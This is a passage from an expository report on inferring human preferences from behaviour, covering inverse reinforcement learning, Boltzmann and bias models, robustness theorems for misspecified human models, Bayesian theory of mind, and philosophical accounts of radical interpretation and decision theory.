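Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. Their experiments use demonstrations instead of speech. A literal person does what is best for her, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach an observer what she wants. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on it is allowed, a literal person uses the grass or the pavement with equal probability, but a pedagogic person always uses the grass, to show that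 it is allowed. The robot, which starts out giving a probability of 0.5 that grass is allowed, sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, the probability falls to 0.33. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero, which is far too low if she was not trying to teach.

They prove that this is the worse mistake in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Write H<sub>lit</sub> and H<sub>ped</sub> for the literal and pedagogic person, and R<sub>lit</sub> and R<sub>ped</sub> for robots that assume each of them. Then

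$$U(H_{\text{ped}},R_{\text{ped}})\ge U(H_{\text{ped}},R_{\text{lit}})\ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{lit}})\ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{ped}})$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it assumes. The middle inequality holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. Therefore, a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

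Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours could be safe or lose the player points. Some participants were only trying to score well, while others knew that a learner would study their route. Milli and Dragan compared a literal robot, which assumes that people are only trying to score well, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are teaching. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. One reason may be that about 30 per cent of these people fit the literal model better. In simulations, however, that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90 per cent, so people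 must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

Applying the result to speech is a reconstruction, but if it holds, listeners risk reading too much into requests. In the flight example, a listener who thinks the speaker is describing her general tastes will be 89 per cent sure that she likes JetBlue. If she was only pointing out today's flight, he should have stayed at 50 per cent.

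A natural response is to give the robot a model that predicts people better. Milli and Dragan tried this with a mixture of the two models, and the robot's inferences didn't improve. They also prove that better predictions can make inferences worse, using an example with nine data points, which can be thought of as shoppers. Three want anchovies and six want tuna, and a third of each group leave with nothing. One model correctly gives everyone a one-third chance of leaving empty-handed. A second model wrongly puts the chance at two-thirds for those who want tuna, so it predicts the shoppers' behaviour less well. Suppose an observer who thinks either preference is equally likely sees someone leave with nothing. Using the first model, the observer still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the person wanted tuna. Using the second, the observer raises this to 67 per cent, which matches the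 share of empty-handed shoppers who wanted tuna. The second model gives the better inference because its mistake about behaviour happens to cancel the observer's mistake about how many people want tuna.

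## Noise: telling mistakes from wants

A wrong model of behaviour can lead to the right inference by luck, as in Milli and Dragan's example, but engineers can't rely on that. Every method of preference inference needs a rule for which behaviour to treat as a mistake. Ng and Russell's method treats no behaviour as a mistake. In the Boltzmann model, people make mistakes at random, but fewer when more is at stake. This is a substantial claim about people, and it can be false in ways that no amount of data will reveal.

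### Strength of desire and reliability of choice

In the Boltzmann formula, β and the reward appear only as a product. Suppose a shopper takes tuna over anchovies 88 per cent of the time. He may have a weak preference and choose carefully, valuing tuna by 1 more with a β of 2, or have a strong preference and choose carelessly, valuing it by 4 more with a β of 0.5. The formula predicts the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from his purchases which is true, however many we observe. Raising the rewards can also make someone look more rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a walker on a grid with two rewards. When they raised both rewards from 1 to 4 and kept β fixed, the walker's route came closer to a perfect planner's.

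Engineers usually pick a value for β and accept the reward scale that results. This is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an engineer who assumes the wrong β still recovers a reward function that ranks every policy correctly, because the mistake only multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Assuming a constant β causes errors when β varies. Suppose the shopper buys fish in the morning, when his β is 2, and bread in the evening, when he is tired and his β is 1. He values tuna over anchovies by 1, and rye bread over white by 1. An observer who assumes a β of 1 all day will conclude that he cares twice as much about which fish he gets as about which bread. The same error occurs when an observer compares a careful person with a hurried one and assumes the same β for both.

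### The misleading label

The Boltzmann formula also implies that whatever a person chooses more often is what he wants more. Suppose the shopper wants tuna, but the anchovy tin has a large picture of a tuna steak on it, and he takes that tin 70 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the model that best fits his purchases satisfies

$$\sigma(r_{\text{anchovies}}-r_{\text{tuna}})=0.7,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{anchovies}}-r_{\text{tuna}}=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

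The model gives the wrong tin an advantage of 0.85. Setting β to 5 would shrink this to 0.17, but no positive β would reverse it.

More data only makes the observer surer, because random slips cancel out over many purchases but the picture on the tin pushes every purchase in the same direction. Suppose the observer is comparing two hypotheses, that anchovies are worth 1 more than tuna and the reverse. With β at 1, each tin of anchovies multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, and each tin of tuna divides them by the same number. If the odds start even, seven tins of anchovies and three of tuna bring them to 55 to 1 in favour of anchovies. After twenty purchases in the same proportion, they are about 3,000 to 1.

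An observer who knew about the picture would reach the opposite conclusion from the same purchases. If the picture would also lead someone who wanted anchovies to buy the wrong tin 70 per cent of the time, each purchase of anchovies favours a desire for tuna by 7 to 3. The first ten purchases together then favour tuna by about 30 to 1.

### Temptation and false belief

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for several kinds of mistake at once. It models people who choose with Boltzmann noise and who may also have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. A person who discounts like this might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when day 30 comes, take the $100 rather than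 wait another day for $110.

In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 5 to her and the café is worth 8.

| Where Alice is | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 steps away: 5/4 = 1.25 | 5 steps away: 8/6 = 1.33 |
| Next to the doughnut shop | 1 step away: 5/2 = 2.5 | 3 steps away: 8/4 = 2 |

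Evans and colleagues call Alice Naive because she doesn't foresee that she will switch. Beth, who has similar tastes but is Sophisticated, foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Someone who plans well would have no reason to take Alice's walk, whichever place she preferred, but the walk narrows down a Naive person's preferences considerably. With these numbers and no noise, she would take it only if the café were worth between 7.5 and 10. If it were worth less, she would have gone for doughnuts from the start, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted them.

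Evans and colleagues gave the program three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one taking the longer route to the café. The program compared many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and planning type, and calculated how probable each was given the walks. It put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and so treated the trip to the café as noise.

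Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. A different experiment offers better evidence that people reason in this way. After seeing two walks that suggested a taste for the café, 120 people rated "giving in to temptation" as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's, and "avoiding temptation" as the best explanation of one like Beth's. But when another 71 people wrote their own explanations without having seen those two walks, they more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer doughnut shop. The program ranked the explanations in much the same way, because temptation explains these walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range.

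Agreement with human judges is an imperfect test because people may systematically misread each other, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority. Their model also equates Alice's preferences with her undiscounted utilities, which makes the doughnut a mistake by definition, although whether it is one may be partly a normative question.

### Biases that help an observer

Like Ramachandran and Amir, Chan and colleagues studied simulated people whose rewards they had chosen. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

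$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

They then changed one part of the equation at a time to produce different biases.

| Part of the equation | Biases produced by changing it |
|---|---|
| Taking the best action (max) | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities of outcomes (P) | Optimism, pessimism, an illusion of control |
| Rewards (r) | Feeling losses more keenly than gains |
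| Adding present and future reward | Caring mostly about the best moment |
| Discounting (γ) | Short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting |

The main test used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. When the program had a correct model of the simulated person's bias, it often inferred the rewards better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Every type of bias except the one about losses had this effect at one or more strengths.

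A perfect planner may do the same thing under many different reward functions. In a simulation of a car merging into traffic, a program had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the program gave the true function a typical probability of 0.25, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would overtake by going off the road if speed mattered enough to him, and this difference raised the typical probability to 0.50.

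Noise can help for a similar reason. An observer who already knows that the shopper wants tuna can't learn how much he wants it from flawless purchases, but can infer this from how often he slips if β is known.

When the program instead wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one case, a short-sighted walker went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away for him to take into account. The program inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one. In many cases, the program did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. This is encouraging, but each simulated person had a single bias with a known formula, and real people have many.

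### How accurate the model must be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a program can't learn the rule for mistakes from the behaviour it is interpreting if its only other guide is a bias towards simple explanations. So it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards.

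In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person who is as close as you like to the assumed model in every situation, but whose rewards are very far from the inferred ones. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact angles in the data. This hardly affects her overall behaviour, but it greatly changes how well each reward function explains the observations. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived.

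Their second answer is a guarantee. Write θ* for the parameters of the true reward function, θ̃ for the inferred ones, π* for the person's actual policy and π̃ for the assumed one. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged here over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the behavioural model also halves the limit on the error in the rewards. The main condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem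 that violates the condition. But in their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the rewards.

The guarantee helps little when the label is misleading, because the model is then badly wrong. If tuna is worth 1 more than anchovies and β is 1, the model predicts that the shopper will take anchovies 27 per cent of the time, but he takes them 70 per cent of the time.

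### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters, which can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves the parameters a long way without changing which policies are better. Reversing the sign of some very small rewards hardly moves the parameters, but it turns the best policy into the worst.

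Skalse and Abate therefore compare reward functions with a measure called STARC. It removes differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales each function to the same size, and measures the distance between what remains. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance also guarantees that someone who acts on one function will not score very badly on the other.

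Now let f be the behavioural model that an engineer assumes, and g the way people really behave. Each is a function that turns rewards into a policy. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- If f turns R<sub>1</sub> into the same policy that g produces from R<sub>2</sub>, then R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are at most ε apart.
- If f turns two reward functions into the same policy, they are at most ε apart.
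- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- f and g are different.

The first condition does most of the work, because the engineer sees a policy that g produced from the true rewards and looks for rewards from which f would produce it. For Boltzmann rationality and the causal-entropy model, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g if and only if

$$g=f\circ t,\qquad\text{where}\qquad d\big(R,t(R)\big)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } R$$

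Here t is a rule that replaces each reward function with a nearby one. The model tolerates only mistakes that make a person behave exactly like a standard chooser with slightly different wants. The misleading label fails this test because it makes the shopper behave like a Boltzmann chooser who wants anchovies, and the distance between that reward function and his own is 1, the maximum.

Assuming perfect optimality is worse, because this assumption fails the second condition for small values of ε. If a shopper always takes tuna, we can't tell how he ranks sardines and anchovies, so several quite different reward functions fit his behaviour even when the model is correct.

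Skalse and Abate also prove that neither the Boltzmann model nor the causal-entropy model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. If a shopper takes tuna 50.5 per cent of the time and an observer with limited data estimates 49.5, the observer will get the shopper's preference backwards. The observer can't tell how much this error matters. The shopper might be nearly indifferent and have little to lose, in which case STARC exaggerates the error by ignoring scale. But he might also care a great deal and choose almost at random, since a lower β can offset larger differences in reward.

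### Discount rates and slippery ground

The most surprising theorems concern small errors in the discount factor and in the transition function, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model unaffected by certain cancelling bonuses and penalties, as all the standard ones are, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can leave a distance of 0.5 or more.

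They explain this with an environment in which someone can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose, similarly, that a man can go straight home, which is worth 0, or go to the gym first. The exercise is worth −179 to him, and the glow he feels on the way home is worth 200. His discount factor is 0.90, so the gym is worth −179 + 0.90 × 200, or 1, and he usually goes. An engineer who knows about the glow tries to infer the value of the exercise, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. The engineer therefore values the glow at 182 in advance and concludes that the exercise must be worth −181.

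| | Cost of exercise | Later glow | Value of the gym at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His actual rewards | −179 | 200 | 1 |
| The inferred rewards | −181 | 200 | −1 |

Under the man's own discount factor, the inferred rewards imply that he should go home. The error of 0.01 leads to this result because the cost and the benefit are large and nearly cancel. If they were ten times as large, an error of 0.001 would have the same effect. Estimates of how people discount the future vary by far more than this.

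The theorem about transition functions works in a similar way, and Skalse and Abate illustrate it with slippery ground. A woman on ice tries to step to the right and is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Moving straight right is worth −1 to her, and sliding diagonally to the right is worth 2. Trying to step right is therefore worth 1 on average, so she keeps doing it. An observer who doesn't know that the ground is slippery will conclude that she likes moving straight right. A robot that acts on this conclusion on dry ground will give her −1 at every step.

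The same theorem covers false beliefs, since a person's policy depends on where she expects her actions to lead. If a shopper is mistaken about what is in each tin, an engineer who assumes he knows will use the wrong transition function to predict his choices, even if the engineer is right about the tins.

These theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Chan and colleagues found that approximate models often work, but they averaged over a limited set of possible rewards, so their finding is compatible with the theorems. Skalse and Abate suggest that engineers might avoid some of the problems by ruling out reward functions in which large numbers nearly cancel. This works only if the true reward function is among those that remain, and people who exercise, study or visit the dentist may well have reward functions that would be ruled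 out.

### Whyte's normal conditions

Philosophers who explain desire by its causes and effects also need a rule for telling mistakes from wants. Whyte hoped that appealing to normal conditions would provide one for cases like the imitation chocolate.

Whyte proposed that an outcome is what someone wants only if it would keep ending the desire and reinforcing the behaviour that led to it, however much the person's perception improved. Imitation chocolate fails this test because someone with a good enough palate would notice that it was fake. Whyte saw that two simpler definitions of "normal" conditions would not work. Defining them as those in which only the desired thing ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour uses the content the theory is supposed to explain. Defining them as the usual conditions fails because mistakes can be usual.

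This proposal also gives the right answer about the misleading label. With better eyesight, or a closer look, the shopper would see what was in the tin and take the tuna. By contrast, the Boltzmann model's ideal shopper, whose β is infinite, takes the anchovies every time. Raising β removes departures from the inferred reward function, which here were the occasions when he got what he wanted.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that Whyte's proposal is circular, because we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what that person wants. Whyte's defenders can reply that an improvement could simply be an increased ability to tell things apart, which we can describe without mentioning anyone's wants.

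However, this reply allows too many improvements. If the shopper could distinguish individual molecules, we could learn little about what he wants now from his reactions to tins of fish. A finer palate might also change his desires, making him want one variety of tuna when any would have done before. To exclude these cases, Whyte would have to say which distinctions matter to the shopper's present desire, and that depends on what the desire is for. So Hattiangadi's charge seems correct, although the circularity comes from choosing the relevant improvements rather than from the idea of improvement itself. Shojaeenejad avoids the problem by treating the most basic desires as desires for experiences, so that normal conditions are not needed at that level.

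### Three readings of "normal"

Whyte's reading of "normal" is idealised, because it concerns what would happen if the person perceived things better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two others. On a statistical reading, which Christopher Boorse and others apply to biological functions, functioning is abnormal if it is atypical. On a functional reading, a part of an organism works normally if it does what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured it for doing. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so it would be malfunctioning even if most pineal glands had the same defect.

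These readings differ on the two mistakes that caused the most problems for the Boltzmann model. Applying these readings to the shopper and to Alice is a reconstruction.

| Reading | The shopper takes the mislabelled tin | Alice gives in to the doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Normal, because he does it 70 per cent of the time | Normal, if she usually gives in |
| Functional | Unclear, because his eyes and brain are working properly | Normal, if selection favoured eating rich food within reach |
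| Idealised | A mistake, because he would choose tuna if he saw better | Unclear, because she can already see both places perfectly well |

The Boltzmann model is close to the statistical reading, since it treats a person's less frequent choice as the mistake. A statistician could get a different answer by counting all the labels the shopper has ever read, most of which were accurate. The answer therefore depends on what the statistician chooses to count.

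The functional reading allows for frequent mistakes, which is its great advantage, but it struggles when the fault lies outside the person. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down to water without oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate water without oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Similarly, the shopper's visual system correctly detected a picture of tuna.

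Idealised theories often depend on the functional reading as well. Conditions are not ideal for forming beliefs if the person is blind or psychotic, so a theory that appeals to ideal conditions needs an account of a properly working mind. Even Fodor's theory refers to an "intact" perceiver, according to the encyclopedia.

Defining mistakes about wants in biological terms is also difficult. According to Schulte (2019), most naturalists take a desire to be for some effect that it has the function of producing. *Naturalizing the content of desire* argues that this standard account is deeply problematic and proposes an alternative meant to assign plausible and determinate contents. Determinacy is hard to achieve because the shopper's desire for tuna may have the function of getting him tuna, protein or a longer life, and the tin of anchovies is a failure only if the function is to get tuna. Ward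 (2026) argues that treating states that direct behaviour as representations helps to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome even when conditions vary. If that idea extends to desires, the best evidence of what the shopper wants would be whatever he still gets when the shop moves its shelves and changes its labels.

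## Rationality: attributing beliefs and desires together

When a shop changes its labels, which tin a shopper takes depends on what he thinks each one contains. His choice is therefore evidence of what he wants only if we also assume something about what he believes. An observer who is unsure what the shopper believes may never become sure what the shopper wants.

Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about which fish he wants, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he has the two labels the wrong way round. As before, he picks the tin that he thinks holds his fish 88 per cent of the time, so wanting tuna with the labels swapped leads to the same purchases as wanting anchovies with the labels the right way round. After n purchases of anchovies in a row, the probability that he wants them is

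$$\frac{0.9\times 0.88^n+0.1\times 0.12^n}{0.88^n+0.12^n}$$

This comes to 0.80 after one purchase, 0.89 after two and 0.898 after three. As n grows, the powers of 0.12 become negligible and the powers of 0.88 cancel, so the probability approaches but never exceeds 0.9, the prior probability that he reads the labels correctly.

The observer can do better if she knows what the shopper has seen. Suppose he opens the first tin at home and finds anchovies in it, so he now knows which label is which. If he buys anchovies again the following week, the probability that he wants them rises to 0.97, and a third purchase raises it to 0.995. The purchases are the same as before, but the observer now also assumes that his beliefs respond sensibly to what he sees.

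### The student and the food trucks

Cognitive scientists have built this assumption into models of how people understand one another. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* used Bayesian inference to work out people's goals from their actions, assuming that people act rationally. Like most IRL programs, their early models also assumed that the person knows the state of the world. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) dropped that second assumption and inferred beliefs and desires together.

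In one example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably thought it would be open, but he may have been almost certain it was closed and needed a book so badly that he went in case it wasn't. A strong desire with a weak belief explains his walk as well as a weaker desire with a strong belief. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may only want to leave it in the night drop box.

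The model describes Harold's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the person may not know what state the world is in. He acts on his beliefs about it and revises them by Bayes' rule as he looks around. If y is one way the world might be, x<sub>t</sub> is his position and o<sub>t</sub> is what he sees from there, his new degree of belief in y is

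$$b_t(y)\;\propto\;P(o_t\mid x_t,y)\,b_{t-1}(y)$$

He then chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, with the value of each action depending on his beliefs.

In the experiment, participants watched animations of a hungry student leaving his office. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit his campus, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation, he sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

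An example with invented numbers shows how the same conclusion follows from the model. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the value of a meal, Korean food is worth 60 to the student, and the Korean truck is 5 steps away, so going straight there is worth 55. The corner from which he can see the far spot is 10 steps beyond the Korean truck, and the far spot is another 5. If Mexican food is worth 100, going to look is worth 80 if the Mexican truck is there and 35 if he has to turn back, so he will look only if he thinks the truck is there with a probability above 0.44. If Mexican food is worth 80, that probability has to be above 0.80. The detour, like Harold's walk, is therefore compatible with a weaker desire if the student's belief was more confident. But when he turns back after seeing the Lebanese truck, he shows that it was not the one he was hoping for.

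The 2011 model's estimates correlated with the average judgments of 16 participants at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, report a fuller analysis with similar results. The number of participants and the scenarios are the same as in the earlier paper, so this is apparently a reanalysis of the same data. They also ran a new experiment with 176 people, who knew which food cart the walker preferred and had to infer from his path where each cart was. In one scenario, he sees one cart, goes to look at a second, and returns to the first. Most people concluded that the second was his favourite but closed, and that the first was his next choice.

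The table shows how well the full model and three simpler ones predicted people's judgments in both experiments.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direct link from movements to judgments | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that ignores false beliefs also does worse at inferring desires, as the example of the tins suggests. However, the 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, the full model's estimates had almost no relation to people's judgments. The model in the last row, which has no concept of a belief, predicted judgments about beliefs almost as well as the full model, though it needed five fitted weights. The experiment with the carts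 is better evidence for the full model, because all three simpler models did much worse there.

Researchers have since extended this approach. In *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, Richardson, Baker and colleagues study how the ability to infer beliefs and desires together develops. The program of Evans and colleagues, which inferred a preference for the vegetarian café, accounted for temptation as well as false belief. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) interpret statements about what someone thinks or knows by inferring a coherent set of goals, beliefs and plans from that person's actions. In 2017, Baker and colleagues had left open whether such models could handle beliefs that can only be expressed in language, such as a belief about what someone else wants you to think.

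### Interpreting Karl

The student in the food-truck experiments was a shape moving on a screen, so participants could not be right or wrong about his desires. The results show how people interpret behaviour, and Baker and colleagues warn that people may overestimate one another's rationality. But if Lewis is right that our common-sense theory of persons implicitly defines "belief" and "desire", evidence about how people use that theory also helps to spell out the definitions. This use of the experiments is a reconstruction.

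Lewis's own account of the common-sense theory consists of six principles for interpreting Karl from the physical facts. The most important for desire is the Rationalization Principle, under which an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. The movement he makes should have the highest expected utility of all those he could have made, or be tied for it. Expected utility is the sum of the values he places on the possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable he thinks it is.

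This principle allows the rival interpreter's claim that the shopper wants an umbrella and expects to find one in the tin, but Lewis's Principle of Charity rules it out. Lewis gives Karl, the person being interpreted, the beliefs that we would have formed from his evidence, and the desires that someone with roughly our basic values would have if he held those beliefs. He prefers this to a cruder version of charity, which would give Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. A shopper who has seen many tins opened has no reason to expect an umbrella in one. To the objection that this method judges Karl by our opinions, Lewis replies that the alternative is to use opinions we don't hold.

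The two principles correspond closely to parts of Bayesian theory of mind, though the comparison is a reconstruction. The planner plays the role of the Rationalization Principle, because it makes an interpretation more probable if the person's actions suit the beliefs and desires attributed to him. The prior and the rule for updating beliefs play the role of charity. In the tin example, the 10 per cent chance the observer gives to swapped labels is a judgment about how likely someone with the shopper's experience is to get the labels wrong.

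Most of Lewis's other principles concern language. One is that a person's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires but did not see how to state it.

Donald Davidson gave charity an even larger role. He wanted to interpret a speaker's words and attitudes together, using a theory on which the speaker is "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". *Radical interpretation and decision theory* describes his method in two stages. The interpreter first finds out which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, without knowing what either means. From many such choices, she identifies the expression that means "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". She then works out which sentences the speaker holds true. In the second stage, she assigns meanings that make as many of those sentences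 true as possible. For example, if the shopper holds "this is tuna" true mainly when tuna is present, he probably doesn't use "tuna" to mean umbrellas.

### What preferences determine

Both philosophers hoped that decision theory could provide a way into the circle of belief and desire. They relied on Richard Jeffrey's version, in which people have preferences between propositions, such as its being sunny tomorrow. The desirability U of a proposition X is the average value of the possible worlds in which X is true, weighted by how probable each would be if X were true:

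$$U(X)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid X)\,U(w)$$

In 1966, Ethan Bolker published a representation theorem for this theory. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability function P and a desirability function U such that she prefers one proposition to another exactly when its desirability is higher. The hope was that an interpreter could work out someone's preferences from her behaviour and then use the theorem to deduce her beliefs and desires.

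Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* that this hope leads to a trilemma. Every existing theorem of this kind leaves a person's beliefs underdetermined, applies to no real person, or needs information that the physical facts do not provide.

The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem leaves beliefs underdetermined because more than one pair of functions fits the same preferences. If we set the desirability of a certain truth at 0, then for any suitably small number c another pair that fits is

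$$P'(X)=P(X)\,\big(1+c\,U(X)\big),\qquad U'(X)=\frac{U(X)}{1+c\,U(X)}$$

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman, Karla, who considers two propositions. The first is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career. The second replaces London with Copenhagen. The table adds invented numbers to their example, with c set to 0.5.

| | Probability P | Desirability U | Probability P′ | Desirability U′ |
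|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and success | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and success | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

Both interpretations give Karla the same preferences, including her preference for the London proposition. But she thinks the Copenhagen proposition more likely under P, and the London proposition more likely under P′. If there is a fact about which she thinks more likely, we cannot tell from her preferences. They determine only the product of probability and desirability, which is 0.40 for London and 0.25 for Copenhagen under both interpretations. For a similar reason, purchases determine only the product of β and the reward in the Boltzmann formula.

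Some philosophers accept that interpretation has no unique answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea from W. V. Quine through Davidson, Lewis and Daniel Dennett. Davidson compared the interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures. The comparison seems wrong for Karla, because changing the scale never reverses which of two days was warmer. The indeterminacy is also a problem for Davidson's second stage. If Karla holds a sentence true when she gives it a probability above some threshold, the two interpretations can disagree about which sentences she holds true, and so about which sentences a charitable interpreter should try to make true.

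Stronger axioms can remove the ambiguity. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem gives a unique probability function, but it requires preferences about "constant acts", which have the same outcome whatever the world is like. Suppose Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity. She would need a preference about an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible. If having beliefs and desires required preferences like these, probably nobody would have beliefs or desires.

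Other theorists add information instead. James Joyce supplements preferences with facts about which propositions the person thinks more likely, but those facts are part of what an interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see what choice would reveal a preference between the two conditionals. Savage's theory has a similar difficulty, because the theorist lists the states, acts and outcomes, and Karla may not divide the world that way.

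More realistic theories of choice also face the trilemma. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention prospect theory, which psychologists designed to describe how people actually choose. It assumes that people simplify a decision before making it, and an interpreter usually has to ask them how they simplified it.

### The trilemma and preference inference

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* does not discuss machine learning, so the application of its trilemma to preference inference is this report's own. Most methods face more than one of the three problems, and the table lists each method's main one.

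| Method | Main problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's IRL | Inapplicability | Nobody always acts optimally |
| Boltzmann and maximum-entropy IRL | Inaccessibility | The engineer supplies the states and actions, and assumes the person knows where each action leads |
| Reward models | Underdetermination | Raters who value length and raters who mistake it for quality can give the same judgments |
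| Lang and Forré's evaluator models | Inaccessibility | The engineer needs to know a good deal about what the evaluator believes |
| Rational speech act models | Inaccessibility | The engineer supplies literal meanings and the words the speaker considered |
| Evans and colleagues' program | Underdetermination | Temptation, false belief and ordinary preference can explain the same walk |
| Bayesian theory of mind | Inaccessibility | The engineer lists the beliefs and desires the person might have |

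The state space and action set in an IRL program resemble Savage's lists. Both are a theorist's description of a situation, and the calculation works as intended only if the person sees the situation in much the same way. In the food-truck model, for instance, the only things a student can want are the three kinds of food. If he went round the building to look for a friend, the model would still attribute the detour to a desire for lunch. Any surprise he felt at the menu would also have no effect on the inference.

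An engineer can use any facts she can find about people's beliefs, so for her this is a practical risk that further evidence can reduce. She can ask people what they thought their options were, or add possibilities to the list if her model predicts badly. For a philosopher, though, starting from such a list is as circular as starting from choices already labelled by kind of fish.

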